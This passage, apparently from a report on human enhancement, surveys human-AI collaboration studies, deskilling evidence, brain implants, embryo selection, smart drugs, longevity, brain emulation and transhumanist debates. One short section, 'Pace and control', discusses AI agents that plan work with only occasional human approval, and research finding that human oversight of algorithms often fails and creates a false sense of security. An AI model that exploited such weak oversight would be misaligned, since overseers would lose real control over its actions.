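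These experiments also leave out many ways of working with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues could include only tasks that people and AI can each do alone, and in more than 95 percent of the systems the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. In an office or laboratory, people often divide a job so that each partner does what it is best at. Only three of the 106 experiments tested a fixed division like this, and their average gain (g = 0.22) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. For creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, the average was also slightly positive (g = 0.19) and equally uncertain.

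People are poor judges of whether AI is helping them. In a 2025 randomised trial described by Margondai and colleagues, Joel Becker and colleagues let 16 experienced programmers use AI for some of their tasks on software projects they knew very well. The AI made them 19 percent slower, but they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The slowdown is out of date because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, but the misjudgement is a reason to distrust people's impression that they still contribute to work they do with AI.

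The premise that people with machines stay ahead therefore holds for some tasks at some times. It tends to fail once the machine is better at the task than the person, and machines have been improving at most tasks. People may keep an advantage for longer in deciding what is worth doing. These experiments did not test that, because the experimenters had set the goals.

### What people forget how to do

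Socrates complains in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing will weaken memory. It may well have done so, but few people would give up writing to get their memory back. A person who loses a skill to a tool can still be more capable overall, as long as the tool stays available and the person doesn't need the lost skill to use the tool well.

Evidence about earlier tools is mostly reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematics. They also cite a 2025 analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, which found that those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This could be partly because healthier people find technology easier to use.

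For AI, the most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI assistance. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 percent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. Margondai and colleagues caution that the patients before and after were not alike, and that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. They add that an earlier randomised trial had found that this kind of AI did not improve detection, which makes it harder to believe that doctors had come to depend on it.

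Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. In the first session, 83 percent of the ChatGPT users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. They also showed the weakest brain connectivity of the three groups, but other researchers have since published criticisms of the analysis. People unsurprisingly remember little of a text they did not compose, and a few essays per person cannot show a lasting loss of ability.

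A field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) is better evidence, because it compared randomly chosen groups on a test without AI. Nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly but did 17 percent worse in the exam. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 percent and did little or no harm in the exam. The same model can therefore reduce learning or leave it largely intact, depending on whether it does the exercise for the student.

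That experiment is about skills people never acquire, which may be a bigger problem than skills they lose. Specialists who trained before AI can often recognise a bad answer, but their successors may never get enough practice to do so, which would leave them unable to check the AI they work with.

### Pace and control

None of this guarantees that change will be gradual. In Engelbart's loop, better tools help people make better tools, and nothing in the argument sets the speed. People slow the loop because they read and talk at a limited rate and need months or years to learn new methods. The share of the work that they keep, such as Licklider's 15 percent, limits how fast the whole can go. Where the machine does better alone, an employer who removes the person gets better results at lower cost and also removes this limit. Implants might delay this by speeding up communication between person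 and machine, but the person would still have to contribute something that the machine lacked.

The extended-mind argument does not settle who is in control, since Otto's notebook, its example, does nothing until he opens it. Clark, quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, says that thinking remains centred on the organism even when it is not confined to it. The review disputes that this must be so, and suggests that an online machine could be at the centre, with people among its resources. Licklider had already described large automated systems in which the remaining operators mostly did what engineers had failed to automate. He expected that in a true partnership people would set the goals, "at least in the early years".

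Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, offer a possible test. They built a chatbot that answers questions by looking up passages from 58 of Clark's publications, and asked whether these passages were its extended memory. Smart thought not, because a surrounding program chose the passages and passed them to the language model, whereas Otto decides for himself when to consult his notebook. The three did not all agree on how much this matters. By the same reasoning, a person who directs an AI assistant has the extended mind. If an AI agent plans the work and requests only occasional approval from a person, the person's role may be closer to that of the notebook.

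The right to approve or refuse proposals is still a form of control, but only if the person can tell good proposals from bad ones. In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms. Margondai and colleagues report that Green concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight such policies require, and that the policies can create a false sense of security.

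## Altering the human body and brain

Brain implants, embryo selection, drugs and treatments for ageing would change people themselves, unlike notebooks and AI assistants, which stay outside the body. Mind uploading, which would copy a mind into a computer, would go furthest. Implants have produced the most striking recent results of these, though in people who had lost the ability to speak or move.

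### Reading speech and movement from the brain

A brain–computer interface records the brain's electrical activity and translates it into commands for a computer. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (Dohle, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) compares several places to put the electrodes. Arrays of tiny needles in the cortex pick up the firing of individual neurons. Sheets of electrodes on the brain's surface and electrodes on a stent inside a blood vessel record only the combined activity of many cells.

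*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) is the longest record of a speech implant in daily use. The participant is a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes, on needles 1.5 millimetres long, in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, software counts the electrical spikes from nearby neurons. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model then finds the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000.

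Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, compared with about 6 with a head-controlled mouse. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the latest version got more than 99 percent of words right. The system was less accurate in ordinary conversation, where it got 53 percent of his sentences completely right at the first attempt. He corrected another 13 percent and rated 26 percent as mostly correct. The system needs wires through his skin and about 20 minutes of setup each day.

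The table also includes two devices that decode attempted finger movements. Their figures come from Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) and, for the company Neuralink, from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review of implants, gives the error rate of the fastest speech implant, and Dohle and colleagues give the figure for conversation.

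| Method | Words a minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Finger typing, BrainGate trial | up to 22 | 1.6% of words wrong |
| Finger typing, Neuralink | up to 40 | not stated |
| Speech implant in daily use | 56 | 92% of sentences at least mostly correct |
| Fastest speech implant | 78 | 25% of words wrong |
| Ordinary conversation | about 160 | |

Probably only a few hundred people have such implants, though the available counts use different definitions. Dohle and colleagues counted 80 people worldwide, mostly from research published by the end of 2024. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, had 21 participants by January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, and no regulator has approved its device. China has moved faster, and in March 2026 the Chinese company Neuracle obtained the first approval anywhere for an invasive interface as a medical product. Doctors have since written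 12 commercial prescriptions for it. *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026), from the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻, quotes a leading researcher's estimate that about 120 people in China have had an implant for more than a month.

### From restoring a function to exceeding it

These implants read the commands that the brain normally sends to the muscles. In a paralysed person the commands produce little movement, so reading them can make communication nine times as fast. A healthy person already speaks at about 160 words a minute, and to talk faster through an implant, they would also have to think faster about what to say.

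In January 2024, Musk said his goal was for someone like Stephen Hawking to communicate faster than a speed typist or an auctioneer (Fortune, 2024). Neuralink's current target for its speech trial is 140 words a minute, which would greatly help a person who cannot speak, though it is slightly below the average rate of speech.

Cursor control is the ability in which implants have come closest to exceeding normal performance. Researchers measure it in bits per second, and the score rises when the user selects targets faster or from more options. Neuralink says that healthy people using a mouse average 8 to 10. In an October 2026 post quoted by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026), the company announced a record of 11.32.

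Such scores depend heavily on the test. Card and colleagues' participant scored higher with his implant than with an eye tracker on a screen of 196 small squares (2.9 versus 0.8), but lower on a screen of 36 larger squares (1.67 versus 2.59). Comparing the best implant user with the average mouse user also favors the implant.

In August 2024 Musk predicted that implants would beat the existing record by orders of magnitude in the coming years, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The article gives 3.7 bits per second as the best result of a 2017 Stanford study. The increase from 3.7 to 11.32 bits per second took nine years, a doubling about every five and a half years. At that pace, implants would reach 100 bits per second in the mid-2040s.

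The benefit of a faster link between brain and computer may never arrive, because thinking itself could be the bottleneck. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that deliberate human behaviour, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, conveys only about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in far more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar point about input in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that the eyes already deliver information faster than the brain can make sense of it, so a second channel would not obviously help.

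Supporters of enhancement can answer that future implants will do more than read commands to muscles. The company Paradromics plans to eventually use its speech implant for direct interaction with AI, and Vance's *The Merge* describes the hope that human and artificial intelligence will become one. That would require implants that also send information into the brain, which present speech implants don't do. Some evidence suggests that stimulation can help with thinking. In a small 2018 trial, Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, with patterns based on each patient's own activity, and memory scores rose by about 35 percent. But the patients had epilepsy, many already had poor memories, and the improvement was on a picture test, a much simpler task than sharing thoughts with a machine.

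In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s nanorobots will enter the brain through its capillaries, without surgery, and connect the neocortex to computers in the cloud. The closest device so far is probably one that Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT described in 2025. The group attached electronic chips smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected them into mice, where the cells carried the chips to an inflamed part of the brain. The chips stimulated nearby neurons when exposed to infrared light, but could not record anything, steer themselves or communicate with a computer.

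Recording enough neurons is also a problem. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Neuralink's implant has about 1,000 electrodes. On that trend, reaching a million neurons would take ten more doublings, or about 70 years, and the brain has about 86 billion neurons. A new method could break the trend, but it would have to arrive very soon to meet Kurzweil's date.

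Healthy people also have less reason to accept the risks. In Neuralink's first patient, threads pulled out of the brain and left only 10 to 15 percent of the implant working, by Musk's account. The company says it has since improved the signal and has seen no serious harm from the device. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that patient groups are small and long-term monitoring is incomplete, and warns against treating any type of implant as generally safe. A person who cannot speak may reasonably accept that uncertainty, whereas a healthy person might gain only slightly faster control of a cursor.

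### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and can transfer only one or two. A clinic can take a few cells from each embryo, read its DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. Choosing the embryo with the highest score for intelligence gives an expected gain of

gain = average lead of the best of n × accuracy within families × spread among siblings

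The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population. If siblings' scores correlate at 0.5, the standard deviation among siblings is 15 × √(1 − 0.5), or 10.6 points.

Accuracy is the correlation between score and trait among siblings. It is usually lower than the correlation among strangers, because scores among strangers also reflect differences between families, such as how much education the parents had. Assuming an accuracy of 0.3, the gain from ten embryos is 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6, or 4.9 points. The table shows the gain under other assumptions.

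| Embryos | Accuracy 0.2 | Accuracy 0.3 | Accuracy 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 10.6 |

Choosing from ten times as many embryos raises the gain by only about 60 percent, so better predictors would help more than extra embryos. The gain is also an average. With ten embryos and a predictor accuracy of 0.3, the chosen child would score higher than a sibling conceived at random about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the parents chose at random.

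Many IVF cycles produce fewer than ten usable embryos, and not every transfer leads to a birth. If each transfer succeeds half the time and the parents start with the highest-ranked embryo and continue in order, the expected gain from ten embryos falls from 4.9 points to about 3.6.

Published estimates of how much embryo selection could raise IQ differ mainly in how accurate they assume genetic prediction to be. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos, assuming a future predictor that captured nearly all the effects of common genetic variants. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the genetic scores then available would give a gain of about 2.5 points. They also looked at large families with grown children and found that the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

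Companies already sell the service. *The Guardian* reported in October 2024 that the American firm Heliospect was offering couples a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos, which by the formula above implies an accuracy of at least 0.37. In August 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* described two companies that openly offered IQ predictions, Nucleus Genomics for about $6,000 and Herasight for up to $50,000. No child chosen this way is old enough for anyone to compare the predictions with adult results. For now the evidence comes from applying the scores to adult siblings. This is a sensible test, but the results depend on the siblings' ancestry, because most genetic data come from people of European descent and the scores predict less well for others.

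### Drugs for attention and memory

Stimulants such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine help many people with attention disorders. They raise the levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemicals that neurons use to signal to one another. Modafinil, which doctors prescribe for narcolepsy, keeps people awake, though how it works is less clear. In 2008 Henry Greely and colleagues argued in *Nature* that healthy adults should be able to use such drugs, and expected them to become increasingly useful for work and study.

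The measured effects are small. In a 2020 analysis, Carl Roberts and colleagues combined placebo-controlled trials in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no clear effect. Methylphenidate had larger effects on some tasks, improving recall by 0.43 standard deviations. A gain of 0.12 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th while the drug lasted.

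These trials mostly used simple tests. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people a harder one in 2023, asking them to fill an imaginary knapsack with the most valuable items that a weight limit allowed. On each of the three drugs, participants spent more time and tried more combinations than on a placebo, but their solutions were slightly worse. The drugs seemed to increase effort but reduce its quality. People who had done well on the placebo tended to decline the most, which weakens the case for using the drugs to extend the top of the human range.

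Smart drugs are not improving quickly either. Doctors have prescribed amphetamine since the 1930s, methylphenidate since the 1950s and modafinil since the 1990s. These remain the standard examples because nobody has found anything much better for healthy people. Like coffee, they can be useful to someone who has to stay awake.

### Longevity escape velocity

Longer life matters to the gradual view, even though it would not make anyone cleverer, because people who lived long enough could benefit from every later enhancement. Longevity escape velocity is the rate of medical progress that adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey made the idea widely known in the 2000s. Kurzweil expects people who look after their health diligently to reach escape velocity in the early 2030s.

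Past progress has been much slower than forecast. James Oeppen and James Vaupel found in 2002 that life expectancy at birth in the country where it was highest had risen by about three months a year since 1840. Much of that gain came from preventing deaths in childhood and can't be repeated, so life expectancy at 65 is a better guide for people who are already old. In the United States it rose from 13.9 years in 1950 to 19.6 in 2019, or about one month a year. It would have to rise roughly ten times as fast to match the forecast.

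An adult's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years, a rise of about 9 percent a year. To offset this, medicine would have to keep cutting the death rate at every age by about 8 percent a year. Death rates among older people in the healthiest countries have typically fallen by 1 or 2 percent a year.

Progress in extending life also seems to be slowing. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. They found in 2024 that gains had slowed in nearly all of them, and concluded that radical life extension this century was implausible unless medicine could slow ageing itself.

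Kurzweil replies that the old trend is irrelevant because AI will find treatments for ageing and test them in simulations instead of slow clinical trials. Scientists can already slow ageing in animals. In a 2009 study, rapamycin, a drug for transplant patients, extended the lives of mice by roughly 10 percent even though treatment began late in life. Nobody has shown anything similar in humans. Proving that a treatment extends human life takes years. A simulation could replace such a trial only if it correctly predicted how a whole body would respond, and scientists could check its predictions only against more trials. An AI might discover a real treatment by 2032, but it would be hard to know by then that life expectancy had started to rise by a year every year.

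### Scanning and emulating a brain

Mind uploading means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for it. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom set out the steps in a 2008 roadmap. Technicians would preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software would trace every neuron and synapse (a connection between neurons), and another program would simulate their behavior. The process would destroy the original brain. Scanning a living brain from inside would need something like Kurzweil's nanorobots.

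Sandberg and Bostrom thought that the scan would probably have to distinguish details about 5 nanometres across. Electron microscopes can do this, but the size of the brain makes it difficult. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a roundworm, with 302 neurons, in 1986. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published one for an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

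In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex. The images took up 1,400 terabytes. Scanning a whole brain, which is roughly 1.2 million times larger, in the same way would produce about 1.7 billion terabytes. Storage on that scale is conceivable, and AI has already made tracing the neurons far cheaper. But the software still makes mistakes that people have to correct, and even a low error rate would leave many errors among 100 trillion or more synapses.

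A wiring diagram also omits much of what a simulation needs, such as how strong each connection is and how hormones and other chemicals change the way neurons respond. The usual example is the worm. Biologists have had its diagram for forty years and still cannot reproduce all its behaviour from it. But in 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a very simple simulation from the fly's wiring and correctly predicted most of the results of experiments on the neurons for feeding and grooming. That suggests a rough copy might be enough for some reflexes, but it is weak evidence that one would be enough for a person's memories and character.

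### Whether the gains would compound

Hanson doubts that improving human intelligence would lead to runaway improvement. He argues that once people have used the easy methods, each further improvement will be harder to find. Stimulants fit this pattern well, since decades of research on them have brought very little gain, and doubling the dose does not double the benefit. Evolution may also have made most of the simple improvements to the brain long ago, except those with drawbacks that matter less now, such as a greater need for food.

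Embryo selection is a better reply, because parents pass the gain on. A child from a selected embryo could later choose among embryos too, and the second gain would add to the first. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five generations of taking the best of ten could add up to 65 IQ points, again assuming a very good predictor. It is unclear what an IQ of 165 or more would mean for a whole population. But at 4.9 points per 27-year generation, the average would rise by less than 2 points a decade even if every parent took part. Average scores in many countries rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, probably because of better schooling and health, without causing a runaway.

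Shulman and Bostrom also considered breeding several generations of embryos in a laboratory as a shortcut, perhaps at six months each, before any child was born. Scientists would have to grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells. By 2025, biologists had produced healthy mice from eggs made this way, but had not done so with human cells. Even if this worked, the last generation would need about 25 years to grow up and finish its education. The predictor might also fail, because scientists would have built it using data from people with ordinary combinations of genes, and the embryos would be far outside that range.

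The other reply is that gains could compound through machines. An implant connected to an AI would become more useful every time the AI improved, without further surgery. This may well be true, but the improvement would come from the AI, and people without an implant could get most of the benefit by using the AI on a screen.

AI is developing on a much shorter timescale than human enhancement. At the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues assume, two years of software improvements would make AI training about 40 times as efficient, while a child born from an embryo chosen at the start would be about 15 months old. New drugs commonly take ten years or more to reach patients. Implants improve faster because developers can update the decoder without touching the electrodes, but new hardware still requires surgery and years of monitoring. Gains in efficiency, bits per second and IQ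 points can't be compared exactly, but the rounds of improvement differ so much in length that this matters little.

AI could speed up all these routes by designing better drugs, decoders and genetic predictors, but it could do much less about the time a child takes to grow up or a patient takes to show side effects. Uploading would avoid these delays, since an emulated mind could run faster than a brain and copy itself as easily as any program, so it would hardly be gradual. It also looks like the most distant route, and if AI makes it possible, very capable machines will have come first.

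## Transhumanism and the dispute over enhancing people

Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome their biological limits, began to organise in the 1980s, when hardly any of the techniques they hoped for existed. Their opponents, the bioconservatives, think people should resist some or all enhancement to protect human nature, equality or dignity. Much of the argument is about who would make decisions about enhancement, a question that transhumanists themselves have answered very differently.

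### Julian Huxley and eugenics

The biologist Julian Huxley, who became the first director of UNESCO, popularized the word "transhumanism". In *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, Dunér (2025) describes how Huxley sketched the idea in February 1951 as a new religion for the future. Huxley may have borrowed the word, as *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) reports a suggestion that he had read it in the work of the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall, who used it in 1940.

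Huxley (1957), in *Transhumanism*, defined the new belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He thought most people developed only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual potential, and he wanted better education, more beautiful towns, training in spiritual experience and a policy to limit population growth. The essay does not mention implants, drugs or thinking machines. Few bioconservatives would object to most of it, but Huxley also wanted society to aim at the "quality of people, not mere quantity", and his other writings suggest that he meant more than limiting population growth.

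As a eugenicist, Huxley wanted to improve human heredity by influencing who has children. In a 1936 lecture to Britain's Eugenics Society, *Eugenics and Society*, he predicted that eugenics would become part of the religion of the future. He also told the society that it needed to identify "genetically inferior stocks" and make superior ones reproduce faster. He was the society's vice-president from 1937 to 1944, as Bernhardt-Radu recounts in *The eugenicist of UNESCO*, and in 1946 he included eugenics in a pamphlet on UNESCO's philosophy. The commission setting up UNESCO rejected the pamphlet as his personal opinion.

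One of his hopes was to raise the average IQ, perhaps from 100 to 120, so that exceptional people would become more common. If IQ stayed normally distributed with the same spread, the share of people above 160 would rise from about 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 260. At the 4.9 points a generation calculated above for choosing among ten embryos, this would take about four generations.

Huxley opposed Nazi race doctrine. *We Europeans* (1935), which he co-wrote, attacked the idea of an Aryan race, and he believed that individuals within a racial group differed more from one another than the groups did. He also thought that hereditary ability would show only once society had made living conditions more equal. But he did not abandon eugenics. In 1962, five years after his essay on transhumanism, he gave the Eugenics Society another lecture, *Eugenics in evolutionary perspective*.

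Writers disagree about how much this matters for transhumanists today. The philosopher Max More, who named his own philosophy "transhumanism" in 1990, writes that Huxley's use of the word came to light only years later. Dunér finds greater continuity. Later transhumanists kept Huxley's story of a species taking charge of its own evolution but moved the decision from society to the individual. Dunér compares the eugenicist Herbert Brewer, who suggested in 1935 that parents would feel a deeper bond with a child conceived from a chosen donor, with Nick Bostrom, who speculated in 2003 that some parents might find it easier to love an enhanced child.

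Critics who group transhumanism with several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL give this ancestry a lot of weight. An idea's origin can't show that it is wrong, and transhumanists usually reply that the evil of eugenics lay in coercion, such as forced sterilisation. That reply is incomplete because, as Dunér points out, Huxley's later eugenics did not necessarily involve coercion, yet it still ranked people by heredity. Transhumanists therefore have to avoid ranking people as well as coercing them, which is easier when adults alter themselves than when parents choose among embryos.

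### From the Extropians to Humanity+

More and a colleague who wrote as Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and later founded the Extropy Institute. "Extropy" was their metaphor for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* sets out the seven Extropian principles in their 2003 version. They call for endless progress, continual self-improvement, optimism that leads to action, technology as a means to a better life, an open society, independent thinking, and reason over dogma. The principle of endless progress includes lifespans with no fixed limit and rejects political, cultural, biological and psychological barriers to development.

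This programme differs from Huxley's on two points. Huxley wanted man to remain man, whereas More regards human nature as one point on an evolutionary path, to which no one owes loyalty. He expects people to become posthuman, free of disease and ageing, with far greater mental abilities and "morphological freedom", the freedom to choose their bodily form. Huxley also called for a concerted population policy. An earlier version of More's list, *The Extropian Principles*, instead included "Spontaneous Order", which meant decentralised and voluntary coordination.

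The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, and its board described its mission as "essentially completed". That judgement was fairer if the mission was to spread ideas than if it was to remove biological limits, because the institute's mailing list had hosted many of the early arguments about the singularity.

Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. They wanted universities and governments to take transhumanism seriously, and the association worried more than the Extropians did about whether poorer people would get access to enhancement. Its Transhumanist Declaration asserted a moral right to use technology to extend one's mental and physical capacities. It also called for open debate about the dangers and supported the well-being of all sentient beings, including animals and any artificial minds.

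The association renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008, and its *Report on the Meaning of Transhuman* calls it the largest transhumanist organisation in the world. James Hughes, its former executive director, claims that libertarians and singularitarians pushed the left off the board around 2009. Bostrom's work had by then moved to the Future of Humanity Institute, which he led at Oxford from 2005 until the university closed it in 2024. The institute became better known for studying threats to human survival than for promoting enhancement.

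### Singularitarians and political parties

Singularitarians had a narrower aim than other transhumanists. The Extropian Mark Potts coined the word in 1991. At first it meant anyone who believed in a singularity, but it came to mean someone who works to bring one about safely. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, which described the singularity as a natural event that people could achieve and that would benefit the world. That year he also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to hasten it.

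Within eight months, Yudkowsky had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent. He turned to making AI safe, and the institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky once tried to hasten an intelligence explosion. He still believes one is possible, but he now campaigns against it.

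Kurzweil used "singularitarian" more loosely, for someone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. That definition requires no action, and it probably fits more people than Yudkowsky's.

Transhumanist parties have achieved very little in elections. Natasha Vita-More won a local Green Party post in Los Angeles in 1992 on a transhumanist platform, but quit after a year because she found the party too preoccupied with the environment. Russian activists began organising a Longevity Party in 2012. In the United States, Zoltan Istvan stood for president in 2016 as the candidate of the Transhumanist Party, which claimed 880 members in 2019. These results are weak evidence of how many voters would accept enhancement, because small parties do badly in American elections whatever they stand for.

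### The case for enhancement

The simplest argument for allowing enhancement relies on individual choice. Adults may already reshape their bodies through surgery, change their moods with drugs and spend years training their minds. If an adult understands the risks of a memory implant and having one would harm nobody else, a government needs a better reason than other people's distaste to forbid it. In a 2001 essay defending morphological freedom, the right to modify one's own body, Anders Sandberg argued that this right also protects people who refuse to change, including disabled people under pressure to become more like everyone else.

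Competition can make such a choice less free. If half the surgeons in a hospital took a drug that kept them alert through the night, the others might feel obliged to take it too. But university degrees create the same kind of pressure, and a government could forbid employers from requiring the drug without banning the drug itself. More seriously, the argument covers only people who choose for themselves. An embryo cannot choose, so parents who select one exercise power over somebody else, and most bioconservative objections concern that power.

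Bostrom also argues that capacities nobody yet has could be valuable. A chimpanzee can't appreciate philosophy or even know that it is missing anything, and humans may be in the same position compared with more capable minds. He supports this with the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value, which holds roughly that something is good for a person if they would want to want it once they were fully acquainted with it and thinking clearly. On this theory, a posthuman experience could be good for someone who cannot yet imagine it.

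In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen benefits such as music, poetry and science, or harms such as nuclear weapons. The example is a good answer to anyone who sees no possible benefit in greater intelligence, but it gives no way of weighing unknown benefits against unknown harms.

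Another question is whether the person who chose enhancement would be the one to enjoy it. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that many values are relative to the human species, so a person may have little reason to become a being who no longer cares about anything that person valued. Bostrom and Ord reply that children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. The comparison works for moderate changes but is weaker for radical ones, because a child grows into a kind of person that already exists, whose life others can observe and judge.

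### Equal rights and human nature

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama set out the best-known political objection to enhancement in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), and repeated it in 2004 for a *Foreign Policy* feature on the world's most dangerous ideas. Liberal societies give people equal rights even though people differ greatly in strength, beauty and intelligence. Fukuyama thinks this is possible because everyone shares a human essence, which he calls Factor X. It is the whole combination of traits typical of the species, rather than a single trait such as reason or language. He worries that if some people altered that combination in themselves, they might claim more rights than the rest.

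He adds that human traits depend on one another, so engineering out a bad trait could easily remove a good one too. People who could never be aggressive could not defend themselves, and people who never felt jealous might not feel love either.

Bostrom answers that equal rights have never depended on equal abilities. Modern democracies give a brilliant physicist and a person with a severe cognitive disability the same basic rights, and could extend them to a posthuman as well. This shows that enhancement would not make equal rights illogical, but powerful people might still deny them. Groups with a military or economic advantage have often denied others' rights on the basis of much smaller differences. The force of Fukuyama's objection therefore depends on the size of the enhancement. It is weak against a gain of five IQ points, which leaves a child well within the present human range, and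 much stronger against the posthumans whom More describes.

### Choosing for children

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that people whose parents had designed their genes could not see their lives as entirely their own making. A teenager can reject the parents' ambitions by giving up the piano, but cannot reject a genetic design in the same way. Habermas thought that such a one-sided, irreversible decision damaged the equality between the designer and the person designed. He accepted genetic treatment of serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would consent.

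An obvious reply to Habermas is that nobody chooses their own genes, and a child whose genes came from chance cannot contest them either. Habermas can answer that a designed child, unlike one whose genes came from chance, has to live with somebody's plan. That difference is real, but its importance depends on the plan. Designing a child for a career in basketball narrows the child's future in a way that choosing a better memory does not.

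Embryo selection complicates Habermas's objection further. If the parents had picked another embryo, a different person would have been born, so the selected child can't easily complain of losing an undesigned life they were never going to have. His description fits editing the genes of a single embryo much better.

The political philosopher Michael Sandel objects more to the attitude behind enhancement than to its results. In *The Case against Perfection* (2004), he argues that parents should accept their children as gifts and stay open to "the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William F. May. He thinks a drive to master every trait would make people less humble and make parents responsible for traits they had failed to choose. It would also weaken solidarity, because people who see their talents as luck have a reason to share with the less lucky.

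The philosopher Frances Kamm replied that people usually want mastery as a means to some good, such as a healthier child, and that they can love a child unconditionally while trying to improve the child's prospects. Sandel also accepts medicine, which controls nature too, so he needs a clear line between therapy and enhancement. That line is hard to draw in cases such as vaccines and reading glasses. His claim about solidarity is a prediction that nobody can test yet, because no society enhances its children on a large scale. But Sandel is at least consistent, since he objects to ambitious parents' reliance on tutors and coaches for much the same reason that he objects to enhancement.

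Disability critics also object to embryo selection. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, argued that parents who reject an embryo because of one trait let that trait stand for a whole future person. Defenders of selection reply that a judgement about a condition is not a judgement about the people who have it. For example, a woman who takes folic acid in pregnancy to prevent spina bifida implies nothing about the worth of people with spina bifida. This reply is convincing for prevention but less so for selection, where parents choose one possible person over another.

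Other critics question whether disability is bad in itself. Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that a physical disability makes a person different but does not by itself make them worse off, and that much of the disadvantage comes from how society treats disabled people. In a 1999 study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, about 54 percent of people with serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. This is good evidence that outsiders underestimate the quality of disabled people's lives, but weaker evidence that the missing abilities have no value, because people can adapt well to a real loss.

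The social explanation of disability also suggests that enhancing most people could disable the rest, a worry the other critics mostly overlook. Builders, teachers and employers design their work around what most people can do. If most people had better memories, teachers might speed up their courses, and a person with today's average memory would then be disabled without having changed.

### The reversal test

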